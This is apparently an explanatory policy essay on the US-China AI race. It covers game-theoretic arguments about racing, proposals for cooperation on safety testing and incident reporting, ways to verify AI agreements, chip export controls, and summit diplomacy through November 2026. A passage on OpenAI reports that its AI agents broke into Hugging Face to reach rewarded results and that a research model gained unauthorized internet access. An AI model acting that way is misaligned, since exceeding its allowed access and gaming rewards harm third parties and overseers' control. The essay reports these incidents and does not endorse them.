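But this result assumes that racing alone is worth only 2. If it is worth v, the required confidence is 1/(11 − v). At v = 8, a country would have to be 33 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and at v = 9, 50 per cent sure. Above 10, it would race even if it trusted the rival completely, and the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes, like Aschenbrenner, that the United States could win safely would choose a high value for v. The game cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how dangerous winning would be.

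In another example from the same paper, the United States is 90 per cent sure that it can control superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the system, preferring a 10 per cent risk to a 20 per cent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same, a much stricter condition than 11 per cent. The example leaves out war and the danger to American democracy. If these raised the risk of building the system to 30 per cent, the United States would need to be only 70 per cent sure of Chinese restraint.

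The two countries would therefore need good monitoring. Katzke and Futerman note that inspections often fail because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn military secrets. The problem is smallest for weapons that look different from civilian products and play no part in the wider economy. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both as long as it needed the largest data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relied on monitoring data centres might work for some years and then fail.

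Babic and Wong (2026) also consider "race" the wrong word for what the two countries are doing. They describe the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. In that game, a driver who is certain the other will not swerve should swerve himself. Superintelligence differs from the game because a country that held back could still suffer from its rival's uncontrolled AI, whereas a driver who swerves survives. Restraint by one country alone is therefore much less attractive than restraint by both.

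### Can any country stay on top?

Other critics deny that a lead would be decisive. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect to succeed. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If the United States destroyed or intercepted 99 per cent of them, about six would remain, enough to destroy several cities.

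Aschenbrenner's own example, Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, raises the same difficulty. Defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles and drones. That was a triumph against conventional explosives, but if the three or so that got through had carried nuclear warheads, the result would have been a catastrophe. He would answer that superintelligence could do better than 99 per cent, which nobody can disprove because the technology doesn't exist.

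Others think a lead would not last, because spies would soon steal whatever made it possible. People who hold this view can find an encouraging precedent in the atomic bomb. Only the United States had the bomb for its first four years, yet in that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs in the summer of 1948 and was unwilling to start another war. A new weapon doesn't bring dominance until its owner has enough of it and is prepared to use it. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to supply the weapons quickly, but it would still be uncertain whether their owner was willing to use them.

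Fearon's argument contradicts the assumption behind *The Manhattan Trap*, but critics of racing can use both. If superintelligence would be decisive, racing to build it invites an attack, and if it would not be, the United States could survive coming second. Neither case covers a large advantage short of dominance, for instance in hacking, which could be well worth having and which China might not risk a war to prevent. Katzke and Futerman allow for this, since they think the United States can seek a general technological lead without rushing to superintelligence. Their argument is strong against the commission's Manhattan Project but much weaker against a policy of staying ahead.

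### How much worse would a Chinese victory be?

Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, so his case doesn't depend only on American values being better. He trusts free societies because they can correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship could not do. The Chinese Communist Party has already imprisoned huge numbers of Uighurs and ended Hong Kong's freedoms.

Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-dominated world would be better than a Chinese or Russian one, provided that the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. The few people who controlled a superintelligence could dominate other Americans as easily as they could dominate foreigners. Someone planning a coup normally has to persuade many soldiers to take part, but would not need to persuade an army of robots. A race would increase this danger because the government would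 develop the system quickly and in secret, leaving Congress and the courts little time to set limits.

Amodei now shares part of this worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he warns that fully automated drones might obey unlawful orders that trained people would refuse, and he wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation. North criticises Amodei's earlier hopes on different grounds, pointing out that authoritarian governments can control their people with fairly primitive AI, so an American lead might do little for freedom in China.

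A Chinese victory could still be much worse than an American one. But racing makes sense only if that difference justifies a greater risk of losing control, which would be equally bad whoever built the system. In the example below, an American victory is worth 100 and loss of control is worth 0. Racing raises the chance that the United States comes first from 60 to 80 per cent, but it raises the chance of losing control from 10 to 30 per cent.

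| American policy | Average value if a Chinese victory is worth 20 | Average value if a Chinese victory is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful development | 61 | 54 |
| Racing | 59 | 56 |

With these invented figures, racing makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as permanently losing control of AI. Some people think it would be. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials may revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of disaster to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. Recalling the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Unlike extinction, Chinese rule might one day end or improve, however harsh it was.

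### Would the leader slow down?

Aschenbrenner uses his last premise to answer people who fear an accident. He argues that a country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by stopping for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. He thinks a two-year lead would be healthy, whereas a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". A larger lead also allows more caution in the Armstrong model.

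The United States still does not have the lead he wanted. A six-month delay would be twice as long as its present lead of about three months. If OpenAI stopped for three months because China was three months behind, Anthropic and Google would overtake it long before any Chinese company did. So only a government, or an agreement among the companies, could turn America's lead over China into extra time for safety.

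Belfield's history gives little reason to expect that a government would use it this way. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb, and Rotblat was the only scientist to leave over it. US officials learned in 1961 that they had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, but they kept building, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000. In a reply to a reader, Belfield said it was probably harder to stop a sprint than not to start one.

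Aschenbrenner also hopes that once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a deal that included a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Washington tried something similar in 1946, when it was the only nuclear power. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. Stalin's government rejected the plan and built its own bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Aschenbrenner treats as a model, came only when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and helped to negotiate it.

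OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best recent test of whether a leading developer will slow down. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the results their training rewards. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). On 20 September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October.

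In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has its strongest models test the barriers that contain them, and can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A new model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

So OpenAI stopped twice despite fierce competition, without an agreement with its American or Chinese rivals. This counts against the strongest claims on both sides. Competition did not make caution impossible, and OpenAI did not need a two-year lead to stop. But the stops lasted less than four weeks in total, the first covered only part of its training, and the second, in September, followed a breach. Aschenbrenner had in mind a company or government that would delay a promising system for months before anything went wrong, which no leading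 developer has yet done.

Anthropic's conduct is less encouraging. The company had built its reputation on safety, but early in 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures did not keep up, according to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A government with a large lead would still have to want to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner took this for granted, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would share human goals. The evidence so far suggests that a lead gives a government time to be cautious, but that some other pressure, such as a law, a treaty or a frightening accident, is needed to make it use that time.

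### What Amodei and Altman want now

The two most prominent company leaders who have argued for an American lead now also call for international rules. Amodei changed his position in stages. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still described humanity's passage through powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". By June he wanted American law to require independent tests of the most powerful models to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and companies would have to report serious incidents promptly.

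Amodei explained that disclosure rules had seemed enough when the dangers were uncertain, but that his company's Mythos Preview model had since shown how much harm AI could do in cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says he still presented cooperation mainly as an entente, an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out.

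Sam Altman has moved back and forth between supporting international oversight of AI and favoring competition. In May 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence. In July 2024 he published an article in *The Washington Post* whose subtitle included the claim that a democratic vision for AI "must prevail over an authoritarian one". The following year he told the Senate that regulation should not slow American companies down.

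In September 2026 both men asked the United Nations Security Council for shared rules on AI and a system for reporting serious incidents. China is a permanent member of the Council and can veto its resolutions, so they were appealing to America's rival as well as its allies. Two years earlier, Amodei had wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI entered the world.

Both men could make these requests and still want the United States to compete. A country can report accidents and still try to win, and it may win sooner by learning from other countries' mistakes. Shared rules would require more of countries if they limited how fast companies could build stronger systems, and Aschenbrenner expects that kind of agreement to collapse. Company leaders also have an interest in rules that bind their competitors as well as themselves.

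Amodei's position is consistent, since a lead could protect the United States if an agreement failed. But China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States kept restricting Chinese access to chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the rules were meant to keep China in second place.

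## On which AI risks could the two countries safely work together?

To write the shared rules that Amodei and Altman want, American and Chinese experts would have to tell each other something about how they make AI safe. The security objection is that the same knowledge can make AI more powerful, so an American who helps a Chinese laboratory prevent accidents might also help it overtake American laboratories.

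### How safety research can help a rival

Many safety methods can also be used for other purposes. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers can use this method to make a model respect freedom and equality, or to make it loyal to the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks can also help someone train it to carry them out. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, and these are especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips.

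RAND also compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If China's army could make its AI somewhat more reliable, it might put AI into weapons where it had previously considered the risk too high, and those weapons might still fail in a crisis.

Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. A secret that saved Chinese laboratories three months could erase the present American lead. But this objection applies only to secrets. Researchers published the method of learning from human feedback in 2017, and much interpretability research is also public, so Chinese laboratories don't need a joint project to learn about either.

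### Four risks in four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues replace the general objection with four questions about any joint project:

- Would it make the world's most capable AI more capable still?
- Would it help the rival more than one's own side?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks?
- Would it give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

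Only one of the paper's 22 authors, Ferenc Huszár, is at Cambridge, while ten list an Oxford affiliation. For the danger that safety research advances AI in general, however, they cite a 2023 report that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. They then rate four kinds of technical work:

| Joint work on | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
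| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It suits cooperation because inspectors need to learn only whether the claim is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its owners protect it, and a partner might hide a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. To reduce the second risk, Bucknall and colleagues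 suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule on when a company must report an accident. They are the safest area for cooperation because writing them mostly means recording what everybody already knows. Countries can still shape standards to favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have done this in telecoms, but regard it as the exception.

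Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, are riskier because testers look for ways to get the best performance from it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. Tests for biological weapons or hacking also contain specialist knowledge that governments want to protect. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, carries the most risk because a partner could tamper with it or use it to build something harmful.

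These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and the authors did not set out to compare benefits. The missing comparison matters most for protocols, because a protocol that teaches neither side anything new is safe to share but reduces danger only if sharing it leads someone to follow it who otherwise would not.

### What 44 documents have in common

Even when a subject is safe to discuss, the two countries may have little to agree on. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages to look for common ground. The documents included laws, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its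 own people.

None of the eight authors is at Cambridge, but they include Kristy Loke, who wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh on China's strategy, and the translator Jeffrey Ding. Another of the eight, Saad Siddiqui, was also a lead author of the Bucknall paper, so the two papers are not independent of each other. He works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, and people who arrange dialogues have a reason to find promising topics for them.

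The researchers read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or type of rule they discussed, using a list adapted from one at Georgetown University. This gave them 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations. Two authors then separately judged whether the countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly on each subject, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often the coders agreed, so readers cannot tell how closely another team's results would match.

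| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
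| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on chips and data; liability; pilot schemes |

The weak result for privacy is surprising, because the 2020 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues listed privacy among the values that Chinese and Western principles share. But Siddiqui and colleagues looked mainly at documents about AI, and they acknowledge that they may have missed agreement in related laws such as China's Personal Information Protection Law.

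The two countries agree most about ordinary product quality, where a failure usually hurts a company's own customers, and less about dangers that cross borders. American documents often mention biological and chemical weapons. A Chinese standards committee mentioned them in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference in a later draft. Chinese documents discuss the risk of AI copying itself or evading human control, but far less than American ones do.

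The American side of the comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The following month, Vice President Vance said that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues expect considerable continuity between administrations, but it would be safer to treat their American results as a record of the US government's views in early 2024.

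### A shared test before release

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the riskier subjects for cooperation. The two positions are compatible if governments separate rules about testing from the tests themselves.

Suppose both governments want developers to check, before releasing a powerful model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They could share more or less:

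| What they share | What each side discloses | What it gains | How a rival could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to test for, and which results should delay a release | What it fears, most of which is public | A standard that developers in both countries should meet | By proposing limits that hurt only the other side's companies |
| The questions, and methods for drawing out a model's full ability | What its specialists think are the hardest steps in making a weapon | Results that both sides can compare | By training a model to do well on the test |
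| Access to each other's unreleased models | How capable its best models are and how they fail | Direct evidence about the rival's models | By training its own models on the answers, or by tampering |

Only the rules about what to test and when to delay count as a protocol in Bucknall and colleagues' sense. Both countries would gain from these rules, because terrorists can use a model from either country. The United States would gain especially from better testing of Chinese open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

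The documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared suggest that both countries could accept the general idea of testing AI before release, since both called for such tests and for standard ways of doing them. But the tests measured different things. CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much AI would add to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet.

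A model that refused every question about nerve gas could pass a test of its answers. But if its developer released the weights, a user could retrain it to stop refusing, and it might then give detailed information. A protocol that only told developers to "test for chemical and biological risks" would let each government think its own kind of test was the one agreed on. The protocol would need to require testers to remove the model's safeguards first, and to compare how well people perform with the model and with only the internet. The two governments could agree on these requirements without sharing any questions about weapons.

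MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep talks close to this level, with officials and technical experts exchanging good practice on cyber threats, weapons and unreliable AI without negotiating a treaty. They would also leave export controls, access to American models and policy on open-source AI off the agenda. These exclusions would make the talks easier but prevent the two sides from discussing whether a company may release the weights of a model that fails the test.

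Incident reporting is another good subject for cooperation. According to RAND, all three Chinese regulations on AI in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China's experience. Bucknall and colleagues would start with a common definition of an "AI incident" and a rule on who has to tell whom. The two governments have since proposed to alert each other to serious incidents and agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the SI Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

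### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s, American officials gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They did so because a Soviet weapon fired by accident or by a rebellious officer would have endangered Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

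RAND also stresses that the cooperation depended on American and Soviet specialists already having a record of dealing with each other. Without such a record, the United States did not manage similar cooperation with China or Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured it. In Pakistan's case, American officials also feared that better locks would encourage the army to keep its weapons closer to readiness. The failure with China makes the precedent less encouraging for US–China cooperation on AI.

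Some AI safety work resembles the locks. An accident report form or a testing rule is separate from the model and would not improve it. But learning from human feedback helps make a chatbot useful, so an engineer cannot share the safety benefit alone.

Contact between specialists is also fragile. In 2016 the United States and China opened a centre for nuclear security near Beijing, but rivalry has since ended official cooperation there, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" about AI before an emergency, which fits the history of the locks.

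The closest precedent for joint work on verification is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty came into force two years later. But relations were already improving quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the experiment does not show that technical cooperation can start an improvement in relations.

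### Checking a promise about software

Inspectors can count missiles, but a developer can copy an AI model onto a drive and alter the copy without any outsider noticing. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for NIPP, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a "category error" because AI is a general-purpose technology. They also think China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. Hochberg is a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for Geopolitics, so the university has both opponents and supporters of AI arms control agreements.

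The objection is strong against a limit on "AI", but some narrower promises are easy to check. If a Chinese company promises to test an open-weight model before release, anyone can download the model afterwards and repeat the tests, as a US government centre did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. The company could also publish a hash of the version it tested. This is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if they are altered. American promises would be much harder for Chinese officials to check, because the leading American companies keep their weights secret.

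Undeclared models are the most difficult case. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. None of the five authors is at Cambridge, and three are at RAND. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers had trained and tested their declared models as they said, that known data centres were doing no undeclared work, and that nobody had built a hidden one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate sources of evidence:

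- security features inside AI chips, which could record what the chips do
- taps on the network, which could record the data that passes between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spies with little preparation, though a small, loyal team might keep its work secret. Technical methods could eventually give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

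Inspectors could estimate from a data centre's electricity use how much computing it had done and check whether the declared work accounted for all of it, but a small error in the estimate could let a project go undetected. If the centre has 100,000 chips and the estimate can be wrong by 5 per cent, its owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which is about the scale of project the inspectors are trying to catch. With an error of 1 per cent, the owner could hide the work of only 1,000.

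Researchers are now working on the instruments. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current a chip draws can reveal what it is doing, including training hidden inside the declared work of answering users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a computing cluster's traffic without either side having to trust the other's chips. Inspectors would still need another method to decide from the recordings whether the work broke a rule.

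Physical inspections could fill some of the gaps. Scher and Thiergart (2024) think in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that visits to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

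In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. They believe that with serious effort states could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Their estimate covers only technical feasibility, leaving aside whether governments would allow the checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and inspect chips, also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Both China and the United States would have to let foreigners attach devices to their most valuable computers. As an inducement, Baker and colleagues suggest that Washington could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules if it could verify how buyers used exported chips.

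Even good evidence of a violation would not ensure that an agreement is enforced. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. But neither the United States nor China could force the other to admit inspectors, and a government that was refused could do little except leave the agreement.

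## What have the two governments done about AI since 2022?

Since 2022, the most forceful actions the United States and China have taken on AI have been trade restrictions against each other. Together they have produced several declarations, held one day of talks in Geneva, and promised in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing they have agreed on AI provides for inspections, so they have not yet had to argue over who may inspect their data centres.

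### Chip controls and ways round them

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and planned to refuse most applications. It also barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories without permission. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other leading makers of chipmaking equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023.

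The department identified an advanced chip by two numbers. The first is a score for computing power, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and exchanged at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 needed one because it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but needed no licence because it exchanges only 400 gigabytes a second.

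In October 2023 the department dropped the test for data exchange, which brought the A800 under the export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates less than half as fast as the A100 but has fast memory, so it is poor for training large models but good for running finished ones.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
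| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |

President Trump has changed course on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it promised to let them resume, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 as well, for a 25 per cent share. The H200 has about three times the processing performance of the chip Biden restricted in 2022, although the best American chips had improved even more by December 2025.

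China has responded by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its Entity List, which already included the Beijing Academy, to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Less than two weeks later, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

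Trump and Xi Jinping settled that dispute in South Korea at the end of October. China promised to effectively remove its rare-earth controls and to stop retaliating against American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States postponed the ownership rule until 10 November 2026, as Fox Business reported in *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The two governments were now bargaining over technology controls, but in exchange for concessions on minerals and tariffs rather than AI safety.

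### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The Biden administration talked to Beijing about AI risk while restricting exports of AI chips to China. In November 2023 both countries joined 26 others and the European Union in signing the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration did not bind them to any specific action. On the second day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models before release.

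Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed in California to have their officials discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office in January 2025.

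The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution required more than its sponsors were already willing to do.

Biden and Xi stated in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy, so China's agreement was the new development. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting, but neither offered a way to check it.

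Four days after the Lima meeting, government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where they compare their testing methods. China did not attend and had no single national institute to send. In February 2025 a group of Chinese organisations presented a joint body in Paris to fill that role, but China has stayed outside the network.

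At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States refused. A year later, both governments declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

### Rival plans and a new organisation

In July 2025 the two governments published AI plans three days apart. Under the American plan, published on 23 July, officials were to sell complete packages of American AI to friendly countries, enforce the chip controls better and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan combined these competitive measures with some safety work, calling for government experts to test the most capable models for cyber and biological dangers and for research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

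China's plan of 26 July was for governing AI worldwide, with the United Nations in the main role. It called for common standards, shared safety testing and help for developing countries. The plan used the language of cooperation, but it also suits a country that wants other governments to use its technology and standards. China did not offer in the plan to slow its own developers down.

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies. China made the organisation a central part of its AI diplomacy in July 2026, when Xi himself spoke at the annual conference in Shanghai.

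The United States was never likely to join. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This position rules out much of what Beijing proposes, but it leaves room for a deal between the two presidents, which is how Trump prefers to do business.

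### What they agreed in Washington

The first official signs of a deal were faint. Asked on 7 September 2026 whether there would be AI talks, Beijing said only that the two sides were in contact on the subject, according to the state portal China.com.cn. Two weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held their usual pre-summit trade negotiations, this time with AI on the agenda. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. According to Berkowitz, Bessent had focused on creating a channel for incidents.

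Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American list of results late on the last evening as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list the next day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording. The two lists' passages on AI differ in only a few places, so negotiators had probably agreed on a common text.

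| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

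Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Beijing evidently did not adopt his term. In November, Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting used the Chinese word for superintelligence once, when reporting Trump's remarks, and the ordinary word for AI when reporting Xi's.

The difference could matter if a lawyer or official ever had to apply the text. If "superintelligence" kept its older sense, there would be nothing yet to report through a channel for "superintelligence incidents". Nobody in either government seems to mean that, but agreeing on a name would have been the easiest part of agreeing on a definition.

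Neither list limits what either country may build. China's list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, separate from the AI channel, that the two armed forces will conclude "as soon as possible". CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

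### Was this the first dialogue on AI?

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, and the Chinese government called that meeting the first of an intergovernmental dialogue. Twenty-eight months later, on 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. News reports repeated this description, which is wrong if taken literally.

The ministry was most likely speaking about its own negotiations. Diplomats and national security staff handled the Geneva talks. In 2026 the Treasury and its Chinese counterparts discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time, and this was also the first such discussion in Trump's second term. Both governments' use of the phrase "the next exchange" also suggests that the September session opened a new series.

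The trade negotiators who now handle the AI talks know less about AI than the White House staff who went to Geneva, and anything they discuss can become part of a bargain over goods such as soybeans. But unlike the officials who met in Geneva, they meet often and have their presidents' attention.

### What they agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the next summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China would thus learn directly from the Americans some of what the institutes in the testing network learn from one another.

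Trump and Xi met cordially for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi had received Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

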